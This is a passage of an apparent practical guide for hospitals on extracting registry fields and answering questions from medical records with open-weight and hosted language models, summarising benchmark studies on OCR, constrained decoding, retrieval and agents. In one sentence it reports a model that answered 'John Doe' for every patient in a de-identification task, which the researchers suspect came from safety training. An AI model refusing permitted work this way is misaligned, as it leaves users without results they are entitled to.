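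Some of the failures had little to do with reading the text. The answer key kept the transcripts' misprints, so a model that fixed one had the row marked wrong. Models also had to decide which courses counted as computer science or mathematics, and the paper doesn't report how often two people would agree on that. When the researchers ignored grades in scoring, or grades and credits together, scores rose by anything from less than 0.01 to more than 0.1. Many rows were still wrong, so much of the trouble was in picking the courses and copying their names.

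#### Why some models scored near zero

The scoring software needed every answer in a fixed table format. If a model added text, left out a required field or got stuck repeating itself, the software replaced its answer with an empty table. Schubert and Bießmann think this is the most likely reason for the scores of Gemma 3 and LLaVA. The smallest Qwen3 model is also known to get stuck in loops. We can learn almost nothing from these scores about how well the models read.

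Barzelay and colleagues found a similar fault in Qwen3-VL 2B, which scored 34.2% on all their page images but 91.5% on the pages where its output had the right format. It often put correct values inside a copy of the field definitions from its instructions. If a model scores near zero, a hospital should look at the raw output before rejecting the model, because changing the field list or adding a small repair program may fix the problem.

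The study is a fair warning about running a model with no preparation, but it tested no hosted models, so it doesn't show that open-weight models are worse. The newest models it tested are also about a year old.

### Is the gap larger on page images?

VAREX gave each model the same forms as text and as images. Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash led Qwen3-VL 8B by 5.3 points on plain text, 2.1 on aligned text and 0.7 on images at 200 dots per inch. At 50 dots per inch, the lead grew to 37 points, with Gemini at 93.8% and Qwen3-VL at 56.9%. The hosted GPT-4o also fell, to 65.7%, while the small open-weight InternVL3.5 2B lost less than five points, so the difference comes from how each model handles images and not from its license.

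Those models date from 2024 and 2025. The next table compares open-weight and hosted models in tests from 2026. The *OCRBench v2* scores come from its public leaderboard in March, and *Dr. DocBench* (2026) consists of difficult pages from many subjects. All scores are out of 100, but they measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model | Hosted lead |
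|---|---|---|---|
| *OCRBench v2*, extraction | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B: 93.3 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 93.9 | 0.6 |
| *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, pages in 17 languages | OvisOCR3 0.8B: 88.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 86.4 | −2.4 |
| *Dr. DocBench*, difficult pages | Qwen3.5-Flash: 57.5 | GPT-5.5: 61.9 | 4.4 |
| *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, clean pages | Qwen3.8-27B: 80.5 | Claude Opus 5: 83.0 | 2.5 |
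| Same pages, photographed or screenshotted | Qwen3.8-27B: 73.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 75.7 | 2.1 |
| Doulcet and colleagues, tables | Infinity-Parser2 Pro: 86.2 | Claude Opus 5.5: 94.1 | 7.9 |
| Doulcet and colleagues, forms | LightOnOCR-3 4B: 75.0 | GPT-6.1 terra: 79.0 | 4.0 |

The gap is therefore not generally larger on page images than on clean text. It is a few points on most printed pages, including photographed ones, and about eight on tables under a strict scoring method. Poor resolution and handwriting can make it much larger, although the evidence for this comes from small or older open-weight models. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* also found that photographs and screenshots lowered the scores of specialist OCR models by 13 to 14 points on average, and those of general vision-language models by only nine.

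Some teams tested their own products. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose hosted document service came first in their ranking with 90.1, and Alibaba reported OvisOCR3's results itself. How testers run a model can matter even more than who tests it. Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.2 on tables in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* and 36.7 in the test by Doulcet and colleagues. Both tests include hard tables, so a difference that large probably comes from the prompt or output format. A hospital can't assume it will get the higher accuracy without testing the model on its own pages.

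### Which route for which document

If a PDF contains reliable text, the hospital should extract that text with the layout intact and skip OCR. Adding the page image helps a little with tables and is the only way to catch handwritten notes or stamps.

For scans of typed letters and reports, a sensible default is to extract the text with an OCR tool that preserves tables, then pass it to a language model. The stored text is also useful later for searching a patient's record. A simple OCR engine that outputs loose blocks of text may be enough for plain paragraphs but is a poor choice for tables.

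A vision-language model is better suited to forms with checkboxes and pages whose layout carries much of the meaning. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored about 10% lower with OCR text alone than with the image. For business documents, *OCR or Not?* (2026) found that strong vision-language models did about as well with the image alone as with OCR text added. *ExStrucTiny* also found that open models got worse as the number of values to extract grew, while closed models held steady even above 50. A long table is therefore worth splitting into several requests.

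Handwritten records need a person to check every field that matters. If there are many records, a hosted model under a suitable contract may be worth the legal work, because a first draft with 85% accuracy is more useful than one with 45%.

#### What to inspect by eye

Before extracting anything, someone should lay a few dozen page images from each source next to the text that the software produced. The sample should include the worst pages as well as typical ones. The person should look for:

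- values under the wrong column header, and rows that have merged or disappeared
- decimal points, minus signs, units, dates and patient numbers
- boxes that changed from ticked to unticked, and blank fields that now contain something
- crossed-out text that reads as current, and text hidden by stamps
- sentences or tables that are not on the page at all

Vision-language models that go straight to the fields should also transcribe these sample pages, so that there is something to compare.

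Low resolution is the easiest problem to fix. If the paper still exists, rescanning faint or low-resolution pages may help more than a better model. Some pages can't be recovered, though. Two reviewers for *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* found that 83 of the 1,475 photographed or screenshotted pages were too degraded for them to verify the text. The hospital needs to set such pages aside before the job starts, because no model should fill in registry fields from them.

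## Extract fields from each document

Once every report is in text form, a model can fill in the registry's fields. Open-weight models that fit on one graphics card now copy stated facts, such as the year of an operation, about as accurately as people do. The models do worse on fields that need judgment. In published tests, the difficulty of a field and the clarity of its definition affected accuracy more than the choice among good models did.

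### Define each field

A definition of the field "tumor size" needs to state which diameter the registry records, in what unit, and what to enter when the report gives none. The name alone is too vague when a report lists several diameters, such as those of the invasive tumor, the polyp it grew in and the removed tissue.

Writing such rules takes a few rounds. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, wrote yes/no questions about notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Short, plain questions gave poor results, so a physician added rules. A patient who takes nintedanib, a drug for lung scarring, counts as having the disease. A visit to the emergency room doesn't count as a hospital stay. If a note gives conflicting diagnoses, the doctor's final assessment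 takes priority. The physician revised the rules three to five times, until the model answered every question correctly on ten practice notes.

This work can also expose mistakes in data that people have already entered. While writing the instructions for liver tumor reports, Spaanderman and colleagues found gaps in the human annotations and had to correct those too.

### Write the schema

A schema is a machine-readable description of the output. Most tools use JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, and JSON Schema, a standard for stating which fields and values the output may contain. Here is a short invented report:

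> Right hemicolectomy, March 14, 2025. Invasive adenocarcinoma of the cecum, 42 mm in greatest dimension, arising in a 60 mm polyp. The tumor extends through the muscularis propria into the pericolic fat. Metastases in 2 of 18 lymph nodes. pT3 pN1b.

A schema for five fields could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "organ": {
      "enum": ["colon", "rectum", "breast", "lung", "other", null]
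    },
    "t_stage": {
      "enum": ["T0", "Tis", "T1", "T2", "T3", "T4", null]
    },
    "size_evidence": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Exact words that give the tumor size"
    },
    "size_mm": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
      "description": "Largest diameter of the invasive tumor. Ignore polyps and specimens."
    },
    "lymphatic_invasion": {
      "enum": ["present", "absent", null]
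    }
  },
  "required": ["organ", "t_stage", "size_evidence", "size_mm", "lymphatic_invasion"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The correct output is:

```json
{
  "organ": "colon",
  "t_stage": "T3",
  "size_evidence": "42 mm in greatest dimension",
  "size_mm": 42,
  "lymphatic_invasion": null
}
```

"Enum" introduces a closed list of values, and "null" means that the report doesn't mention the field. The report doesn't mention lymphatic invasion, so the right answer is null. "Absent" would mean that the pathologist had looked and found none. The evidence field comes before the number because a model writes from left to right, so it copies the relevant phrase before it fills in the size.

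### Force the output to fit the schema

A model that only receives the schema as an instruction may still add a friendly sentence, forget a bracket or write "stage 3" instead of "T3". In *Lot Machine* (2026), a test on auction catalogs, quantized models running locally produced no valid JSON at all from instructions alone. Constrained decoding prevents this by controlling which tokens the model can write:

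1. Before the job starts, the software turns the schema into a map of valid outputs, which lists what may come next at every point.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software looks up the current point on the map and sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and moves to the next point.
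5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the output is complete, and only then lets the model stop.

The scaling in step 4 is a simple division:

new probability of a valid token = its old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all valid tokens

Suppose the model has written the "T" of a tumor's T stage. For the next character, it gives a probability of 90% to "3", 4% to "2" and 6% to "x", because doctors write "TX" for a tumor they can't assess. The schema doesn't allow TX, so the software removes the "x", and the probability of "3" rises to 90 ÷ 94, or 96%.

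The same mechanism can turn a sensible answer into a wrong one. Suppose a report gives no stage, and the model assigns 97% probability to null and 3% to the quotation mark that opens a stage. If the schema doesn't allow null, the quotation mark rises to 100% and the model has to write some stage, which then passes every format check. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this as the main danger for small models, which benefit when constraints remove formatting errors but do worse when constraints turn visible format failures into correctly formatted wrong answers.

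Valid output can therefore still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

Enforcing the schema can also lower accuracy in other ways. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss seems avoidable if the model reasons freely first and the schema is enforced only on the final answer. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six small Qwen models worked this way on a letter puzzle, and enforcing the JSON format at the end raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The margins of error were often larger than these gains, so the safest reading is that enforcement did no harm. The limit on output length must leave room for the reasoning. An early score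 of 27% for Qwen in *Inference for Reasoning Models* came from reasoning that the software had cut off.

If the hospital runs the model itself, it makes sense to turn on the schema constraint and compare the extracted values with and without it on a few hundred reports. The software that enforces the schema often doesn't add it to the prompt, so the field descriptions should go there too.

### Add examples and split hard questions

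Worked examples show the model how to handle cases that the rules describe badly. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from July 2024, on 947 Dutch reports. Without examples, the model got the number of microbleeds (tiny old bleeds in the brain) right in 80% of reports and the number of infarcts (areas damaged by strokes) right in 66%. Many errors came from confusing a count that the report gave with a missing one. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 92% for microbleeds and 81% for infarcts.

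Those figures come from choosing, as examples for each new report, the three practice reports that shared the largest proportion of words with it. Because the examples change from one report to the next, the server can cache only the instructions that come before them.

Including examples in the prompt doesn't always help. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve small models found six symptoms in 1,000 one-line complaints from Chinese clinics. Qwen3-8B reached an F1 score of 0.89 with the simplest prompt and 0.82 with examples. Examples probably add little when a complaint is as short and clear as "fever for 2 days".

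If a field is still unreliable, the hospital can split it into a chain of smaller questions. For the registry, the first could be whether the report describes a malignant tumor. If so, the next asks for the organ, and the third asks for the stage using only that organ's staging rules. Spaanderman and colleagues compared this kind of chain, called a prompt graph, with five other methods. The chain was best in 37 of 105 combinations of model and task, prompting with three examples in 28, and plain instructions in six. Where the chain was best, it improved on plain instructions by 12.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for three examples where those were best. A hospital that chose the chain in advance would probably gain less, and processing would still take much longer.

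An error in an early step also carries through to the end. Dalmia and colleagues had models pick out the sentences in a discharge summary that called for action and then sort them into categories. GPT-5.2 missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in the first step, and the second step could not recover them. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system that converted 2.1 million German reports on a hospital's own machines. The system chose a template for each report and then filled it in. Reports covering several body regions made up 16% of the test set for the first step but caused 44% of the errors. The registry will have the same trouble with reports that describe two tumors. It needs either a schema that accepts a list of tumors or a first question that asks how many there are.

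### Check the output with ordinary software

A short program can reject many bad answers without a person or a model. CIDER, the system of Posta and colleagues, checks whether the output is valid JSON and asks the model again up to three times before it skips the document. None of their 2,073 reports produced invalid output. For the registry, the program could also check that:

- the words in the evidence field appear in the report exactly as written, and contain the extracted number
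- the year of surgery isn't later than the date of the report
- the lymph node stage fits the number of affected nodes

These checks catch invented values, but they miss the error when a model gives the polyp's 60 mm as the tumor size instead of 42 mm, because both numbers are in the report.

If the reports follow a fixed template, ordinary software can also do most of the extraction. *Who labels best?* compared rules, radiologists and language models on CT reports about blood clots in the lungs. Rules alone reached an F1 score of 0.81. Using a language model only for the fields where the rules failed raised the score to 0.99 and took one hour for the whole set, compared with 8.1 hours for open-weight models alone.

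### How accurate the models are

#### Beyond a certain size, bigger models add little

Spaanderman and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on about 4,000 reports in Dutch, English and Czech. The six tasks covered liver tumors, melanomas, dementia and other conditions. They chose leading models of each size as of June 2025 and scored them from 0 to 1. The table gives each group's average score, using the best prompting method for each model.

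| Group | Parameters | One of the models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 150B | DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 40B to 150B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 |
| Small | 4B to 40B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.77 |
| Tiny | Up to 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.57 |
| Specialized for medicine | 27B to 70B | MedGemma 27B | 0.73 |

Mistral Small, which fits on a single GPU, ranked first overall. A hospital with one workstation therefore loses very little on this kind of work if it avoids the smallest models. It also gains nothing by choosing a model for its medical-sounding name.

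A score of 0.77 is close to the level at which human annotators agree with each other. On melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81, while two human annotators agreed at 0.76. On Czech sarcoma reports, the best model scored 0.76 and human agreement was 0.78. Ambiguity in the reports or the field definitions therefore explains much of why the scores fall below 1.

#### Some fields are much harder than others

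Posta and colleagues compared the output of CIDER's model, Qwen3-VL 32B from late 2025, with the reference registry that experts filled in by hand.

| Field | Reports compared | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2,009 | 99.5% |
| Year of surgery | 2,067 | 98.1% |
| Organ | 1,886 | 95.8% |
| T stage | 937 | 95.6% |
| N stage (lymph nodes) | 485 | 92.4% |
| Histology (tumor type) | 2,004 | 87.5% |
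| Tumor size | 1,757 | 78.1% |

If all 100,000 registry reports gave a T stage, about 4,400 of the extracted values would differ from a curator's at this rate. Tumor size matched less often, and 11% to 13% of the values didn't match even with a 10 mm difference allowed. The figure for sex may overstate accuracy for hospitals that remove names before extraction, because Hungarian first names usually reveal a patient's sex.

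The percentages cover only reports for which the experts had entered a value. The model also supplied a T stage for 713 of the 1,136 reports where the registry had none, and nobody checked those stages against the reports. The study therefore doesn't show how often the model invents a stage when the report has none, which is the error a registry most needs to know about.

#### Yes/no questions are easier than long lists

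Chen and colleagues ran 12 models ten times each on 100 clinic notes, with ten yes/no questions per note. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, both from August 2025, got 97.5% and 97.0% right. Three lung specialists' individual answers averaged 96.2% when scored against the consensus the specialists later reached. The hardest question was whether the patient's breathing symptoms had worsened, which most models got right 80% to 90% of the time. Doctors often copy text forward from earlier notes, so a note could contain a mention of more coughing in one place and a description of the patient as stable in another.

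The team then had the two gpt-oss models choose among seven types of lung disease in a single question. Accuracy fell to 91.1% for the larger model and 88.0% for the smaller one. Some of the trouble was with the format of the answers, since the models sometimes wrote "HP" and sometimes "hypersensitivity pneumonitis", or listed several candidates in order of likelihood. Constrained decoding with a closed list of values would prevent both problems. The team also put less work into this question than into the yes/no ones, so the remaining gap is probably smaller than six to nine points.

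#### Where small models failed

The most discouraging results come from *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, the Lausanne study. It tested six models (8 to 24 billion parameters, from early 2025 or before) on French hospital records, with instructions but no examples.

The easiest task was finding a planted fact. The researchers hid two sentences in discharge letters, one naming a dinosaur and the other giving its color, and asked for the color. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 0.998. Phi-4 14B had the best score, 0.35, for finding the side effects of immune therapy in 400 letters. The last task was to mark personal identifiers such as names, dates and phone numbers in 3,687 records. The best models scored 0.33 to 0.34, while a much smaller model the hospital had trained for this one task scored 0.94.

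Details of the last result suggest that the models could read the records but didn't do what the task required. Five of the six scored zero on names, but one of these, Falcon3 10B, scored 0.90 on dates. Another of the five, Meditron3 8B, answered "John Doe" for every patient. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid revealing names.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference in accuracy comes from how hard the fields are. A model can copy a planted color from the text, but it has to judge whether immune therapy caused a patient's colitis. Accuracy also varies by field within single studies. On melanoma reports, the best model in the test by Spaanderman and colleagues scored 0.98 on the number of dividing cells and 0.30 on whether the report revised an earlier one. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, which used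 300 German reports, every model matched people at listing the organs with metastases but did worse than them at judging whether the cancer was responding to treatment.

The Stanford prompts also came with pages of tested rules, while the Lausanne models had no examples and no special preparation. The Stanford team's first attempts went badly too, so the Lausanne scores may be closer to what a hospital gets at first than to what it can reach after a month of refining its prompts.

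Model age also matters. On the Chinese complaints, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 scored between 0.35 and 0.40, while Qwen3-8B from 2025, which is the same size, scored between 0.78 and 0.89. Both ran at 4 bits. Some of the difference comes from language, because Alibaba trains its Qwen models on a lot of Chinese text. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the Lausanne models.

Document language alone seems to matter less than people fear. CIDER did well in Hungarian. On soft-tissue tumors, the best model scored 0.70 on Dutch reports and 0.76 on English ones, but the human annotators also agreed less on the Dutch reports. Translating everything into English first is usually a mistake. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Information Extraction in Resource-Constrained Settings* (Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), translation lowered Phi-4 14B's average score on Dutch medical tasks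 from 0.751 to 0.533. Mouheb and colleagues found little change for most fields when the larger Llama 3.1 70B did the translating. But the model often turned the Dutch term for "splinter infarct" into "small infarct", and accuracy on that field fell from 66% to 37%.

The studies also count matches differently. CIDER's evaluation marked "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" as wrong if the registry had only "adenocarcinoma", although the longer answer is more precise. Spaanderman and colleagues scored free text by similarity in meaning, so a nearly correct answer still earned most of the credit. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation removed 10 of 23 apparent errors. Models that score 87% in different studies can therefore differ considerably in accuracy.

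### How hosted models do on the same records

Few studies have compared open-weight and hosted models on the same medical texts. The table gives the best model of each kind from those that have.

| Study | Task | Open-weight | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes/no questions (accuracy) | gpt-oss-120b: 97.5% | o1: 97.3% |
| *Who labels best?* | Fields in CT reports (F1) | Several models: up to 0.98 | GPT-4 versions: up to 0.98 |
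| Dalmia and colleagues | Finding sentences that call for action (F1) | DeepSeek-V3.2: 0.661 | GPT-5.2: 0.813 |
| Dalmia and colleagues | Sorting them into seven categories (average F1) | DeepSeek-V3.2: 0.446 | GPT-5.2: 0.570 |

The gap is negligible on clearly defined fields. The hosted models in the first two rows are old, but a newer one could improve little on 97% or 98%. On the discharge summaries the gap is large, even for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far too big for a single card. MedGemma 27B, which fits on one, scored only 0.459 at finding the sentences.

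The discharge task is hard because it depends on what a doctor would infer. For example, "Warfarin anticoagulation was initiated" describes a past event, but it means that someone must keep checking the patient's blood. Some labels are also inconsistent. In one medication list, the annotators marked two antibiotics as needing follow-up and left six other drugs unmarked. Dalmia and colleagues suspect that the scores therefore understate every model's performance. The inconsistency probably doesn't explain the gap between models, because they were all scored against the same labels.

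The registry's basic fields are clearly defined, so there is little reason to send the reports to a hosted model to extract them. If the hospital later wants to extract planned follow-up, a comparison with a hosted model would be worthwhile.

### Very large schemas defeat hosted models too

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF files with five schemas. The largest schema, for company financial reports, had 369 fields. Each model tried it on seven reports, and none of the 42 attempts produced valid output. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

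Output length seems to be the main obstacle. A completed financial schema is about 24,400 tokens long. The credit agreements in the same test averaged 137 pages but needed only 13 fields and about 900 tokens of output. The four models that accepted such long files got 81% to 87% of those fields right. Most of the failures were empty answers or formatting errors such as a stray comma.

The providers' own constrained decoding lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because the services rejected some schemas outright. All three providers refused a 31-field résumé schema that had worked 62% of the time as a plain instruction. The software that enforces schemas on open-weight models also varies in which JSON Schema features it supports, so a self-hoster should test the schema before the job starts.

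The usual remedy is to split a large schema into groups of perhaps 10 to 20 fields and send one request per group. The document should then come before the questions in the prompt, so that the server can cache it and process it only once. The registry needs only a handful of fields, so one request can cover them all.

### When fine-tuning pays

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on labeled examples of one task, which changes its parameters. The small model that scored 0.94 in Lausanne was a version of RoBERTa that the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 annotated documents. RoBERTa models label text instead of writing it and have at most a few hundred million parameters.

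Such models do best at tagging every occurrence of something in a text, or at sorting text into categories whose boundaries are hard to put into words. On the discharge summaries, a fine-tuned model of this type beat GPT-5.2 both at finding sentences and at sorting them, scoring 0.668 against 0.570 on the sorting. In *Specialty-Specific Medical Language Model for Immune-Mediated Diseases* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 0.59 at tagging medical terms, well below a model trained for the task.

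General models are competitive on other kinds of task. Builtjes and colleagues compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Llama 3.3 70B on 28 Dutch tasks. RoBERTa had the higher average score, 0.819 against 0.760, but Llama did better on 14 tasks and RoBERTa on 11. Llama was good at extracting numbers such as lesion sizes but weak at tagging, partly because the test required an awkward output format.

Labels are the main expense. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes two cheaper ways to get them for fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. A stronger model can label real reports or write artificial ones based on a few real examples. Either way, the stronger model receives patient text, so a hospital that wants to keep that text in-house would need a larger open-weight model for this step.

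For the registry, fine-tuning makes sense if a field is still unreliable after careful prompting, its definition is unlikely to change, and the hospital already has a few thousand manual entries. Removing names and other identifiers from text is the clearest case for fine-tuning, because every hospital needs it and the definition hardly changes. Prompting is enough for a tumor stage that the report states outright. A fine-tuned model can memorize parts of its training data, so the hospital should guard the model file as carefully as the records themselves.

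## Answer questions over a person's records

A clinician or caseworker asks something different each time, and the answer may draw on years of notes, whereas in extraction the same questions apply to one document at a time. Current open-weight models find about as many of the relevant facts in long records as hosted models do, but both leave out roughly a quarter. Hosted models do much better than open-weight models when every answer must come with its exact source.

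### Why this is harder than extraction

A long record often doesn't fit into a prompt. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tests models on BRIE, a set of 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital. The questions are about the notes of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each and as many as 9,319. The largest context windows in the study held about a million tokens, but one answer depended on a fact about seven million tokens back in the record.

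Copied text also makes dates unclear, since a 2019 finding can appear in a 2024 note as if it were new. Of the 508 questions, 232 need facts from more than one visit. One was about a patient's history of pancreatitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two episodes linked to alcohol, in 2020 and May 2022, but left out admissions in June and August 2022 when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who read that answer could suspect the wrong cause for the patient's new pain.

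Without a schema to follow, the model has to decide for itself whether a normal lipase result belongs in the answer.

### Four ways to choose what the model reads

The model answers from the text in its prompt, so the main decision is how to choose that text. In the earlier example of a penicillin reaction recorded only in an eleven-year-old letter, the letter might mention a rash after amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

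#### The most recent notes

The simplest software adds the notes to the prompt, newest first, until the window is full. It needs no search index, but it misses the penicillin letter if later notes fill the window. Long prompts also take a lot of compute to process, and every 100,000 tokens take about 26 GB of attention cache in the 32B model from the hardware calculations.

#### Search by keyword

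Search software first cuts the notes into passages. Cahoon and colleagues used passages of 4,000 characters that overlap by 400, so that a sentence at a boundary usually stays whole in one of them. The software then scores each passage against the question, commonly with a formula called BM25, and gives the model the best 50. Each word of the question adds this much to a passage's score:

rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × passage length ÷ average length))

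Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and k and b are settings (1.5 and 0.75 in the Stanford test). In a passage of average length, one mention adds 1 × rarity and four mentions add 1.82 × rarity, so repeating a word has a limited effect on the passage's score. The rarity factor makes "penicillin" count for far more than "patient".

Keyword search works well for drug names, codes and anything else that people always write the same way. A search for "penicillin" would probably miss the letter about amoxicillin, because the letter doesn't contain that word.

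#### Search by meaning

This method needs a second model, called an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the embedding model converts every passage, and the software stores the lists.
2. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way.
3. The software compares the question's list with each passage's list by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.
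4. The language model receives the passages with the highest totals, along with the question.

If each list had only two numbers, a question might become (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) would then score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The lists in the Stanford test had 4,096 numbers each.

Search by meaning has a good chance of finding the amoxicillin letter, because texts about antibiotics and rashes tend to get similar numbers. But if staff have copied "no known allergies" into hundreds of later notes, those passages could take all 50 places. The Stanford team's embedding model also needs about 16 GB of memory to hold its 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

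#### Repeated search

The language model can also run the search itself. It plans what to look for, calls a search tool, reads the results and decides whether to search again. If a search for "penicillin" finds nothing, it can try "amoxicillin", then "rash", then letters from the allergy clinic. Software that works this way is usually called an agent. Each question takes several model calls, and the model may stop searching too early.

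### What each method finds

To build BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions and reference answers from the notes, and physicians checked them. They then broke each reference answer into separate facts. The table gives recall for seven of the nine models, measured as the share of those facts that a model's answer contains.

| Model | Type | Most recent notes | Keyword | Meaning | Repeated search |
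|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 0.790 | 0.698 | 0.797 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 0.720 | 0.671 | 0.753 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 0.734 | 0.644 | 0.725 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | 0.683 | 0.652 | 0.749 | 0.641 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.752 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Open-weight | 0.747 | 0.673 | 0.764 | Not tested |
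| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open-weight | 0.748 | 0.682 | 0.758 | Not tested |

Opus scored 0.78 with the most recent notes according to the paper's text, and 0.790 according to its detailed results. Either way, it led the open-weight models by about four points, and the open-weight models did at least as well as GPT-5.4. Qwen 3.5 27B, which fits on a single consumer graphics card at 4 bits, did as well as models many times its size.

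For almost every model, search by meaning matched or beat supplying the most recent notes, and the models read 69% fewer tokens on average. It helped most when the evidence was old. For the 63 questions that needed a fact from more than 180,000 tokens back, recall with the most recent notes was 0.16 lower than for the other questions, while the search methods showed no significant drop. Search by meaning is therefore the obvious first choice for someone who runs the model on their own graphics card.

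#### Most errors are omissions

The models rarely made things up. The notes supported 99.2% of the facts in a sample of their answers. But even the best combination left out a fifth of the reference facts.

Models sometimes left out information even when the evidence was in the prompt. One question asked for the latest bone marrow biopsy of a patient with myelofibrosis, a bone marrow disease. When given the most recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 contradicted itself about whether there had been a biopsy. When given notes retrieved by a search based on meaning, it found the report, which described normal bone marrow function.

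The scores probably exaggerate the problem. A question such as "what treatment has this patient had for the rash?" has several reasonable answers, depending on the period and level of detail the doctor has in mind. Physicians accepted at least one alternative reading for 87 of 100 sampled questions. Scoring each answer against the reading that suited it best raised recall by 0.12 on average. Recall also favors long answers and counts minor and serious details equally. Opus's lead may be partly due to longer answers, since only 43% of the facts in its answers were in the reference, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4.

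Users can't see what a system has missed, so a system that finds nothing about penicillin should say that it found no mention in the passages it searched, instead of just answering "no".

It is safer to extract critical facts, such as allergies, from every note in advance and keep them in a list. The Stanford team did something similar to prepare its questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from the notes and removed duplicates, which shrank the average record from about 100,000 tokens to 33,000 in a sample of 25 patients. The team didn't test whether models answer better from such a list, but many more records would fit whole in a prompt.

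### When repeated search is worth it

Repeated search did badly in the Stanford study but well in one from Munich. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, ran gpt-oss-120b on a single H200 card inside their hospital. They tested it on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer treated over many years. Pairs of oncologists had answered the questions independently, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. The table shows how often the system agreed with the final answers.

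| Method | Agreement with the specialists |
|---|---|
| One search by meaning | 71.5% |
| Several rounds of search by keyword and meaning, with re-ranking | 75.4% |
| Newest documents until the window is full | 75.8% |
| Agent with written instructions | 79.6% |

The agent's lead was larger on harder questions. On simple lookups, it was one point ahead of the method that filled the context window. On questions that required applying medical criteria to several documents, it scored 65.1%, about nine points ahead. For the ten patients with the longest records, it was 13.5 points ahead, but ten patients are too few to be sure.

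Much of the agent's lead came from its instructions. The Munich team had written a library of guides for each type of question, covering things such as which documents to consult and which rules to apply. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6%, barely more than the simpler methods. The Stanford agent had no such guides. It could search only by keyword, and with Opus it took about four steps per question. The Munich questions also came from 48 templates that the team knew before building the system, so the guides may help less with questions the team didn't expect.

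In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) found a similar pattern with invented patients whose records they assembled from medical exam questions. They tested each model as an agent that had to find the evidence itself, and with a single prompt containing the relevant part of the chart. For listing a patient's diagnoses across several visits, GPT 5.3 scored 0.84 as an agent and 0.71 with the single prompt. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, scored 0.81 as an agent and 0.67 with the single prompt. The agents did much worse on summaries, partly because some ran out of steps before they answered.

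A hospital could therefore start with a single search by meaning, then add an agent for a few recurring, difficult questions, such as whether a patient meets the criteria for a drug. Specialists would have to write the guides.

The Munich errors show why a person should still check the answers. The agent was wrong on 12.2% of questions, and the specialists disagreed with each other on 13.6%. But the senior specialist judged 58% of the agent's errors clinically significant, compared with 19% of the disagreements between doctors. A supporting citation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In a sample of 96 answers, the cited sources fully supported all the correct ones, but also more than half of those that differed from the specialists' answers. Some of those were defensible readings of an ambiguous record. In other cases, a document the agent never opened may contradict the answer.

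### When every answer needs a source

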